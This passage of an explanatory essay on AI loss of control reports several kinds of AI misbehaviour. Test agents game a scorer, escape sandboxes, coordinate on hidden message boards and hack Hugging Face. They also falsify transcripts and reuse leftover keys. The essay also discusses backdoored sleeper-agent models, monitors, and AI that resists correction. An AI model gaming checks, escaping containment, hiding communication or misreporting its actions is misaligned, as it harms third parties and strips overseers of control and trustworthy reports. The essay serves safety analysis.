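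The facts the filter relies on may also be wrong. A program can check whether a payment exceeds a limit, but Ray points out that a rule against emailing personal data depends on a fallible judge of what counts as personal. If the judge makes a mistake, the filter looks up the permitted actions for the wrong state.

The last assumption is that the surroundings respond in the same way to every agent. The agent can change its own behaviour freely, because the calculation already covers the worst agent. This is an advantage because Ray shows that when blocking changes what an agent proposes next, records from unfiltered runs may not show how well a filter will work. The 3B model, for example, completed far more tasks after a refusal sent it back for confirmation.

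Baheri and Wei exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity. People adapt in this way, though a file system probably doesn't. In the sandbox, requests for confirmation succeeded half the time, whichever model made them. A human supervisor might approve more requests from a persuasive model than from a clumsy one, or stop reading them after a month without incidents. The odds in the old logs would then be wrong for the new agent, even though the list of permitted actions had not changed.

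## Copies of a model outside its developer's reach

The filters in the previous section work only if whoever runs the agent leaves them on. Once somebody else has a copy of the model, its developer cannot make them do that. A developer may give up this control deliberately, by publishing the model, or lose control of agents that break out of a test, and both happened in 2026.

### Weights that anyone can download

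A trained model consists of its *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run, alter and copy the model. In early November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It put them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

Being published is an absorbing state for the model's weights, because Moonshot can delete its files from the site but not from the disks of people who have downloaded them. Forkast gives the size of the previous model, Kimi K3, as 1.4 terabytes, and says people can run copies on machines with no outside connection. A file set that size downloads in a little over three hours at a gigabit per second and fits on one hard disk.

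Running the model is harder than storing it. Just holding its 1.4 terabytes in memory takes 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, so access to hardware still limits who can run a copy at full speed.

A developer's last chance to change course comes just before it publishes a model's weights. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for about twelve days, during which it could have withdrawn the model at any time. Kimi K3 had a similar interval in July, and UK AISI and CAISI, a British and an American government body, tested its hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still lists the weights as due by 27 July. Moonshot went on to publish them, although The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped to develop attacks and that its safeguards did not stop it. The same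 article places the model far behind the leading American ones.

### Taking out a skill before release

Moonshot tried to reduce the danger of K3.1 Pro before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the increase.

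Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot used much more computing power. In about three months, further training took a base that was already public from 33% to 81%. A published model can therefore become more dangerous after its release, since anyone with enough computing power could try the same with their own copy of K3 and include the material that Moonshot left out.

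Removing dangerous knowledge seems to survive retraining better if it is done before a model is trained. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. But the models could still use the information if it was in the prompt, and a determined group could retrain them for longer. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

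### How long a released model stays dangerous

An irreversible release need not cause irreversible harm. Programmers fix the flaws that a model can exploit, and newer models give defenders better tools, so an unchanged copy should become less dangerous each year. Suppose a released model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. The total risk over all future years is about 2% if the annual risk halves every year, but it reaches 63% over a century if the annual risk stays at 1%.

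*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* takes this argument furthest, arguing that if defences could stop even a superintelligent AI from doing harm, open models would no longer threaten humanity's existence either.

Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to analyse a break-in with commercial AI services. The services' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

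This helps only if the risk falls. Retraining can raise it again, and many owners of old equipment never install fixes. Some harm in the early years, such as the publication of stolen medical records, could also be permanent.

### Agents that attacked Hugging Face

AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 carried out the break-in that Hugging Face was investigating. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, with some of OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents responsible for the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reached the internet through flaws in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes.

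The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack.

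Many of these agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They could already work out the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

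The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Fortune (2026) notes that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, most of which had failed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
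| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the software service offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Last recorded action at Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs |
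| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, because their models ran on its own computers, but it took 22 days from the June alert to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts that alert among several signs the company failed to act on. The responders in June found that agents were using the software service to pass messages. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the messages meant, and the alert of 19 July came only because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems.

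Hugging Face could shut the agents out, but it could not stop them at their source and did not yet know whose they were. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the last recorded action there came after the security team cut network access. The cutoff may not have been the only reason the activity stopped, because METR found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Over the next six days, other agents went on attacking OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

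OpenAI then shut down the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and locked away the research model's weights. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models. But it had lost track of one version, even though it had never published the model, and shut that version down on 29 July after finding it in use.

The two companies could rebuild servers and replace stolen passwords, but they could not reverse the copying of private data. Agents downloaded four private code repositories and put some rows from private datasets into public ones. The agents also took private material from another hacking test, though its owners can write new questions. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site.

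### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since tried to shorten the time between an alert and a stop. Under a rule it published in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The company also paused some reinforcement learning to make its research systems more secure.

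Another research model gained limited internet access soon afterwards. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a safe stop for a training run, since halting loses little more than computing time.

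The agents' recorded actions against Hugging Face averaged about 163 an hour. At that pace, they would take one or two more actions in 35 seconds and about 80 in half an hour. They probably acted much faster at their busiest, but a quick halt could still save most of a system under attack.

However, the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. In July, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to a stop. A faster halt would have made almost no difference without earlier detection and a different decision in June.

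OpenAI reports that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had refined its monitoring with this incident in mind, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to recognise. Monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where agents had made it look as though they had run a different command.

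### Could a swarm take over the internet?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. The Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports the warning as part of a renewed debate over whether AI could escape human control.

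Some sceptics doubt the companies' motives. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* objects that a few leading companies present open models as a danger and their own guarded models as the defence. The July attack lends this complaint some support, because the agents ran on OpenAI's closed models. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that when Amodei proposed legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. But a warning can serve a company's interests and still be true, so these objections hardly affect the forecast.

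The July incident is better evidence, though it is mixed. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers to run, most of their actions failed, and they sometimes disrupted one another's work. Some refused to take part. This falls far short of taking over the internet. But the agents did break into Hugging Face, a company with a professional security team, and nobody had told them to attack it.

The Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. One of METR's investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

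For a lasting takeover, agents would need to run copies of their model on computers that its developer does not control. If the model is closed, they would first have to steal its weights, then find enough chips to run it. With an open model, they would not need to steal the weights. Open models are some months behind the best closed ones, but OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of its July agents.

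### What one country could do against worldwide copies

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States might have for acting alone and at short notice if copies of an AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. The pulse is strongest when the warhead explodes less than 100 kilometres up, but each explosion then covers only about 100,000 square kilometres at more than three-quarters of full strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so a data centre might survive while the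 power grid around it failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

The next option is to shut down the internet. The easiest target may be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most names would still work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Blocking the routes between networks would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them abroad.

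Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and Vermeer judges it impossible to disconnect everything in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The copies would still exist, and people would have to find and delete them without the internet.

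The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. One type of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power that the hostile copies need. Another would hunt for the copies and delete them. This second type could run on whole data centres, while the hostile AI might have only stolen capacity. Vermeer considers these programs more promising than a pulse or a shutdown, but highly speculative. People may be unable to control a hunting program that has enough freedom to succeed.

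METR's investigation suggests a further difficulty. METR had so much text to read that it relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that some of these agents adopted the attackers' point of view. One played down the use of stolen credentials because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the message board that the attacking agents had set up.

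The pulse and the shutdown would also weaken the people trying to regain control. In the formula from the first section, they might lower the growth rate a, but they would also lower the available correction U. If a hostile AI kept running in shielded buildings while hospitals, power stations and emergency services failed, the attack would have made recovery less likely.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. The paper leaves out non-technical measures and local ones, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. It also suggests that governments could do more together if they planned before a crisis. The pessimistic conclusion therefore applies to sudden, worldwide action by a single country, and does not show that recovery is always impossible once copies of a model have spread worldwide.

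Governments would also have to agree on what was happening. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise four times in which participants played the president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might already be nearly impossible. In the real attack in July, Hugging Face still did not know which model was responsible when it disclosed the attack on the 16th. The two companies identified the model four days later, when they compared evidence. They might have taken far longer if the agents' operator had wanted to hide, or if there had been no operator.

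### Containment without removal

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a response framework with two steps. Containment stops an AI from spreading and acting, for example by cutting off networks, computing power or electricity. Neutralisation then removes the threat before containment ends. Without this second step, ending containment restores the conditions that existed before it. An AI that works against its overseers might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart them when the networks reopen.

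Suppose a shutdown destroys 99.9% of a million copies, leaving 1,000. If their number doubles every day once the shutdown ends, there will be a million again in ten days. For a 90% chance that no copy survives the shutdown, each copy's chance of surviving must be below about one in ten million, if the chances are independent.

Defenders can eliminate the active copies without finding them all at once if they keep each copy from producing more than one successor on average. At 0.9 successors per copy, 1,000 copies fall to about one after 66 rounds. A dormant copy can survive this decline because it does not need a successor. If the weights are public, somebody can also restart the model from an archive after the last running copy is gone. Having no running copies is then not an absorbing state, just as an item that disappeared from a series of models could return through fresh data.

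OpenAI had already experienced a small version of this reset. On 5 July it took the software service offline and revoked the agents' access. It later rebuilt the service, which erased their messages. It then resumed testing with the same research model, which it had trained while agents could still use the earlier message board and reach the internet. By 8 July, agents had a new message board and were online again. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had fixed the known flaws in July, but had not dealt with the model's behaviour or found everything its agents left behind.

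Gruetzemacher recommends different forms of containment for accidents and for hostile AI. If automated systems accidentally drive one another out of control, a circuit breaker like those in stock markets can halt them and allow a quick restart. A hostile AI can adapt, so Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe steps, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, find that the industry's safety plans have no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anybody detects it.

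Some preparations would enlarge the recoverable region. Gruetzemacher suggests, for instance, that power stations should have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. Food and medicine supplies that can withstand a shutdown would also help, because officials are more likely to order one if they expect people to survive it. If a country can feed and treat its population for a month without the internet, it can keep the internet off for that long while it searches for the remaining copies.

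## A misaligned AI that resists correction

Governments would have to hunt down the last copies of an AI only if it was working against them. Whether that happens depends partly on how the AI behaves earlier, when its goals differ only slightly from what its overseers want. The AI might help them find and fix the difference, or it might hide it. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it accepts and supports correction. Some think a nearly corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible, which would make small mistakes in its goals fairly harmless. Others expect the worst mistakes to stay hidden until nobody can correct them.

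### Returning alone and being pushed back

A system in a basin of attraction returns to its resting point without help, as the lake does when it clears on its own. A system in a recoverable region may need a corrector to bring it back. In the equation from the first section, x′ = ax + u, the difference depends on the sign of a. If a is negative near x = 0, small errors shrink even when u is zero. If a is positive, they grow, and the system comes back only if the corrector acts soon and strongly enough.

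Suppose each AI helps to build the next, and an AI's error is the distance between its goals and the overseers' goals. If the error is below 5, the AI cooperates, and its successor inherits only 70% of the error, plus 0.6 of new error. An error of 4.9 therefore falls to 4.0 in the next generation, then 3.4, and eventually settles at 2. If the error is above 5, the AI doesn't cooperate, and its successor inherits all of the error plus another 0.6, so an error of 5.1 grows to 5.7 and then to 6.3.

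The basin ends at an error of 5. If the overseers can still retrain the AI when its error is 5.1, and doing so reduces the error by 0.2, one retraining returns it to the basin, so the recoverable region extends beyond the basin. If the AI can prevent the retraining, the recoverable region also ends at 5.

### Christiano's ravine

In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) argues that corrigibility has a basin of this kind. An agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in the first agent's preferences passes to all the later ones. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want it to know them better. Each generation therefore has a reason to reduce the error it inherited. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom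 of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

The argument does not cover every AI that accepts correction. Suppose an AI pursues its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values. If it is slightly wrong about them, it has a reason to prevent the correction. Christiano's agent instead acts on what the overseer wants now, so it turns off when the overseer presses a button because the overseer wants it to. An AI needs little knowledge of human values to predict that the overseer wants this, or that people object to being misled. A more capable AI should predict both better.

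Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has objected that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a separate principle for it to reconsider. But he concedes that an AI has to learn corrigible reasoning from training, that this learning can fail, and that corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against such a failure. Some small changes to an AI would also push it out of the basin of attraction, the region in which it tends to become more corrigible. Whether the basin is wide enough therefore depends on which errors training produces, and the argument doesn't settle that.

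### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, doubts that corrigibility will emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In *0. CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target"), Harms (2024) proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. An AI that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist any correction that would make it worse at that. Harms argues that corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that doesn't lead an AI to protect itself from change, and that an AI that nearly has this goal should therefore help its creators to instil it fully.

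What Harms calls an attractor basin looks more like a recoverable region, because the creators have to make the modifications. The AI's part is to report its flaws and leave the creators' control authority intact. The outcome therefore depends heavily on their care and skill. Harms also says corrigibility may be "anti-natural", so that an AI gradually learns to be less corrigible. Harms does not know whether this effect would be stronger than the pull toward corrigibility.

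Harms has since added a warning that the proposal's mathematical measure of corrigibility "failed catastrophically" and that the basin metaphor is flawed. The metaphor suggests that a nearly corrigible AI needs only a small modification to become corrigible. If the last improvement requires a completely different design, engineers have to make a large jump and may land outside the basin. In a review posted under *0. CAST*, a reader replies that the real advantage is weaker and less reliable than a basin, but still important. This seems fair, since overseers are better off with an AI that lets them try again, even if it doesn't improve by itself.

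### When the overseers are wrong too

A corrigible AI also helps overseers whose own values are distorted. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, gives the examples of people who give too much weight to a current ideology and of powerful people who choose advisers to confirm their beliefs. Dai argues that the overseers and their AI could reach good values together only if human values also had a broad basin of attraction. In that case, an AI that tried to learn human values directly could also start with slightly wrong values and eventually reach the right ones, so corrigibility would lose much of its special advantage.

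Being in a recoverable region is not enough to correct a misaligned AI, because someone also has to notice the error and act on it. Auto-GCAS can rescue a disoriented pilot because the pilot's disorientation doesn't affect the computer. If the overseers and their AI make the same mistake, and nobody else can overrule them, no one is left to correct it.

One reply to Dai is that the basin may exist if people are careful enough. People are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of reasoning than about particular moral questions, and good principles help expose mistakes. Dai doubts that humanity will be that careful, and estimated that at most three people were studying this part of the problem in 2022.

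Another commenter argues that distorted values are an existential disaster only if they become permanent. In this view, a corrigible AI leaves room for people to change their minds, while an AI that acts on its best guess about human values might make that guess permanent. Dai answers that overseers who avoid criticism could make their own mistakes permanent, and that people might be able to inspect an AI's learned values and notice what was wrong with them. The disagreement depends on how often people with a powerful and obedient assistant would change their minds, and neither side offers evidence about that.

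### Flaws that testing cannot reach

Conversations with Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, contributed to Harms's doubts about the basin. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) compares the problem to building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders can find and fix every leak that appears there. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so they also have to calculate what waves, salt and rust will do to it and strengthen the parts to withstand them.

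Gillen argues that nobody has a theory that predicts what an AI's goals will be after it has helped to run perhaps ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about those goals. Testing and fixing will remove the visible flaws and then "run out of fuel", because no test exposes the rest.

For example, suppose an AI has 100 flaws, of which 60 show up in tests and 40 appear only in the later conditions. If each round of work fixes half of the flaws that still show up in tests, about one of the 60 remains after six rounds. The engineers have seen a 98% improvement in the test results, but 41 flaws remain, including the 40 that the tests don't detect.

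Engineers usually fix an AI model by training it against examples of bad behaviour until the behaviour stops. This can make misalignment harder to correct, because the model may learn only to pass the test, and engineers then lose the evidence that something was wrong. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly, because an AI may have a desire that does not appear there until the AI has a chance to act on it.

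Gillen concludes that this route is "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen bases this estimate on imagining designs that would pass every available test and still go wrong later. Gillen admits that this exercise can produce many far-fetched flaws and so exaggerate the risk, though it can also miss flaws nobody has imagined. The exercise gives a reason to distrust a clean test record, but it hardly justifies near certainty.

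A commenter asks why the AI, while still mostly corrigible, could not notice a developing problem and report it. Gillen grants that this may sometimes happen, but expects most such changes to be quick, as when a person notices a habit and immediately stops endorsing it. Another commenter points out that people often take a long time to change a habit they no longer endorse, and often lose their religion in stages. If an AI's goals changed that slowly, its overseers would have a better chance to see the change and act.

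*Corrigibility scales to value alignment* (2026) replies that Gillen has shown that alignment is hard in general, but not that any other goal would be safer than corrigibility. This is a good answer for someone choosing between goals, but it doesn't address Gillen's main question of whether to continue on this route at all. The essay also recommends keeping an AI away from unusual situations until it is fully corrigible. It raises the hope that an AI slightly better than people could help them recognise the danger and agree to slow down, but that help is worth having only if the AI is still honest at that stage.

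### What training removes

Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* raises a related concern, that alignment training may change what an AI says without changing its goals. Researchers can test part of this by deliberately giving a model a bad disposition and then trying to remove it.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. They also tried adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. This could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well under testing but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The experiment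 shows that a disposition can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces such dispositions, since the researchers had trained this one in deliberately.

More recent results are more encouraging for some methods. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas, even though the test put the model in the dilemma itself rather than asking it for advice. Stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

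Gillen would predict the last result, while the first suggests that engineers can do better than suppress the behaviour they have seen. But the audits and the fictional dilemmas are still tests on the lake, so they can't show how an AI would behave after redesigning itself.

Adding good examples to suspicious training data might make things worse. The contrast between good and bad examples could teach the model when to misbehave, much as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*, which would make the problem harder to detect. Training can remove some bad dispositions, but nobody can yet tell reliably from a model's good behaviour whether it has done so.

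### What a checkpoint can restore

If training can't be trusted to remove a disposition, the developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the model acquired it. This restores the old weights exactly, whatever the model has learned since. Nobody has to understand the flaw, but the developer must still have a checkpoint that is old enough. If a company keeps its last 12 weekly checkpoints and a flaw stays hidden for 15 weeks, every saved copy contains it.

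Restoring the weights also doesn't undo the model's effects on the world. The keys left over from the July attack, for example, would have worked just as well for agents running on an older model. A model that does research leaves even more behind. If it has written training data, code or safety tests for its successor, the developer has to find and check all of it, or the restored model may soon pick up the same flaw from that material.

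Restoring a checkpoint works best when the model has had little contact with the world. After more contact, the changes that restoring it can't undo may include changes to the overseers' ability to act.

### An error that becomes uncorrectable without growing

The largest error that a corrector can contain is U/a, where U is the strongest available correction and a is the rate at which errors grow. If a is 0.1 per week and U is 1, the limit is 10. Correction at full strength would then remove an error of 4 in an AI's goals in about five weeks. If U falls to 0.3, perhaps because the AI has learned to conceal its flaws or because the staff who could retrain it have come to rely on its advice, the limit falls to 3. The error of 4 can then no longer be corrected, even though it hasn't grown.

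The overseers can no longer correct the AI directly, but this may not be apparent for some time, because under full correction the error grows only to about 4.5 in the next four weeks. They can still recover if they repair their means of correction, restoring U to 1, within about 19 weeks, before the error passes 10. If the AI can also block those repairs, the error of 4 is already irreversible.

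A decline that has only begun lowers the limit too. If U falls steadily at a rate r, the limit today is

U/(a + r),

because the corrector will have less force available later on. With U = 1 and r = 0.05 a week, the limit is 6.7 instead of 10. An error of 8 then shrinks under full correction for about six weeks, to 7.4, and afterwards grows for good. Overseers who looked at the first month's results would conclude that their correction was working.

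An AI that actively resists correction has the same effect as a disturbance. If it pushes the error outwards with a force of 0.7 while U is still 1, the guaranteed limit falls from 10 to (1 − 0.7)/0.1, again 3, even though the overseers have kept all their powers. Nobody has measured U or a for a real AI, so these figures show only how the quantities interact. They do suggest that overseers should monitor their own ability to correct an AI as closely as they monitor its behaviour.

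### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that could kill everybody if it were misaligned. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare such an AI to a space probe, which engineers can't reach for repairs after launch. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can do so only if they survive them. People can safely learn only from AIs too weak to defeat them, but they need to know how a stronger one will behave.

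*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an AI *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed that they should. A prepotent AI need not be more intelligent than people in every way, since it might copy itself too quickly for anyone to stop it.

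The condition about agreement makes the definition strict. PocketOS couldn't recover its database until Railway stepped in. If an AI is prepotent, nobody is left to step in, because the definition already includes everyone's combined controls. If people could stop an AI by cooperating but fail to cooperate, the AI isn't prepotent, although the result may be just as bad. Whether an AI is prepotent also depends on what people are able to do, so one that is prepotent today might not be if power stations had shutdown controls that only people could operate.

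People who favour learning from repeated deployment accept much of this. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that there will be a first critical try but argues that people can learn useful things before it. Weaker AIs also deceive their users, exploit faulty tests and resist instructions, and developers can study these failures while U is still large. The July attack, for example, did limited damage, and OpenAI can now halt its agents much faster. But the company had not learned enough from the June alert to prevent the attack, so surviving a failure doesn't guarantee that anybody learns from it in time.

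The main question is how closely the first AI that people can't stop resembles the last one they could have stopped. If 300 deployments pass without a serious failure, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that the next deployment is like the earlier ones. But the first AI that could succeed in resisting correction differs from the earlier ones in that ability, which is the difference that matters here. The situation is less hopeless than Heaven or Hell, where the agent has no evidence, because earlier models do provide some evidence about later ones. The risk also continues even if the first critical try goes well. Ten generations with a 5% risk each add up to a 40% chance of disaster, unless the risk falls as people learn.

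Small steps between models would make the earlier evidence more relevant and leave more time to use it. But they wouldn't help if the decisive change is the AI discovering that it could now win, which might happen after a very small step.

### A wait before the next model

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way to slow the sequence down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a reactor. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

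The wait lowers a in the formula. Suppose a new generation takes ten weeks and an uncorrected error grows by a factor of 2.7 per generation, so a is 0.1. If the wait adds its full length to every generation, the limits change as follows.

| Wait | Weeks per generation | Growth rate a | Limit with U = 1 | Limit with U = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.100 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 12 | 0.083 | 12 | 3.6 |
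| 60 days | 18.6 | 0.054 | 18.6 | 5.6 |
| 90 days | 22.9 | 0.044 | 22.9 | 6.9 |

With U at 0.3, a 60-day wait would make the error of 4 correctable again, but a 14-day wait would not. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait for itself as an experiment and may extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If errors grow by the same factor in each generation and generations arrive twice as fast, a doubles and the limit halves.

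The table is probably too generous, because a company can keep researching with its previous model, which is only slightly less capable. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

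Eli Lifland, who works there, reaches similar figures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates rest on the group's modelling. Lifland also stresses that they are very uncertain.

Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A pause can be worthwhile even if it hardly changes a, provided people use it to raise U.

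Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead. If talks failed and China raced ahead, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

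The mathematician Olle Häggström also wants a full stop, and compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. The car in the first section would brake to a stop in 39 metres from 90 kilometres an hour, 35 metres from 85 and 12 metres from 50. A driver who could see 20 metres ahead could therefore stop in time from 50 but not from 85. In Häggström's fog the driver can hardly see a hand held out in front, so neither speed is safe. How much slowing down helps depends on how far ahead developers can detect the point of no return, and if Gillen is right about testing, they can't detect it very far ahead.

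## Human control given up by degrees

People could lose control of their future even if no AI ever resisted correction and nobody seized power. In the scenario that Kulveit and co-authors (2025) call *gradual disempowerment*, companies, governments and private citizens hand one decision after another to AI systems because they do each job better or more cheaply. By the end, people may still vote and may even be richer, but what they want has little effect on what happens.

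### Three domains that repair one another

Kulveit and co-authors argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could weaken this need in the economy, politics and culture.

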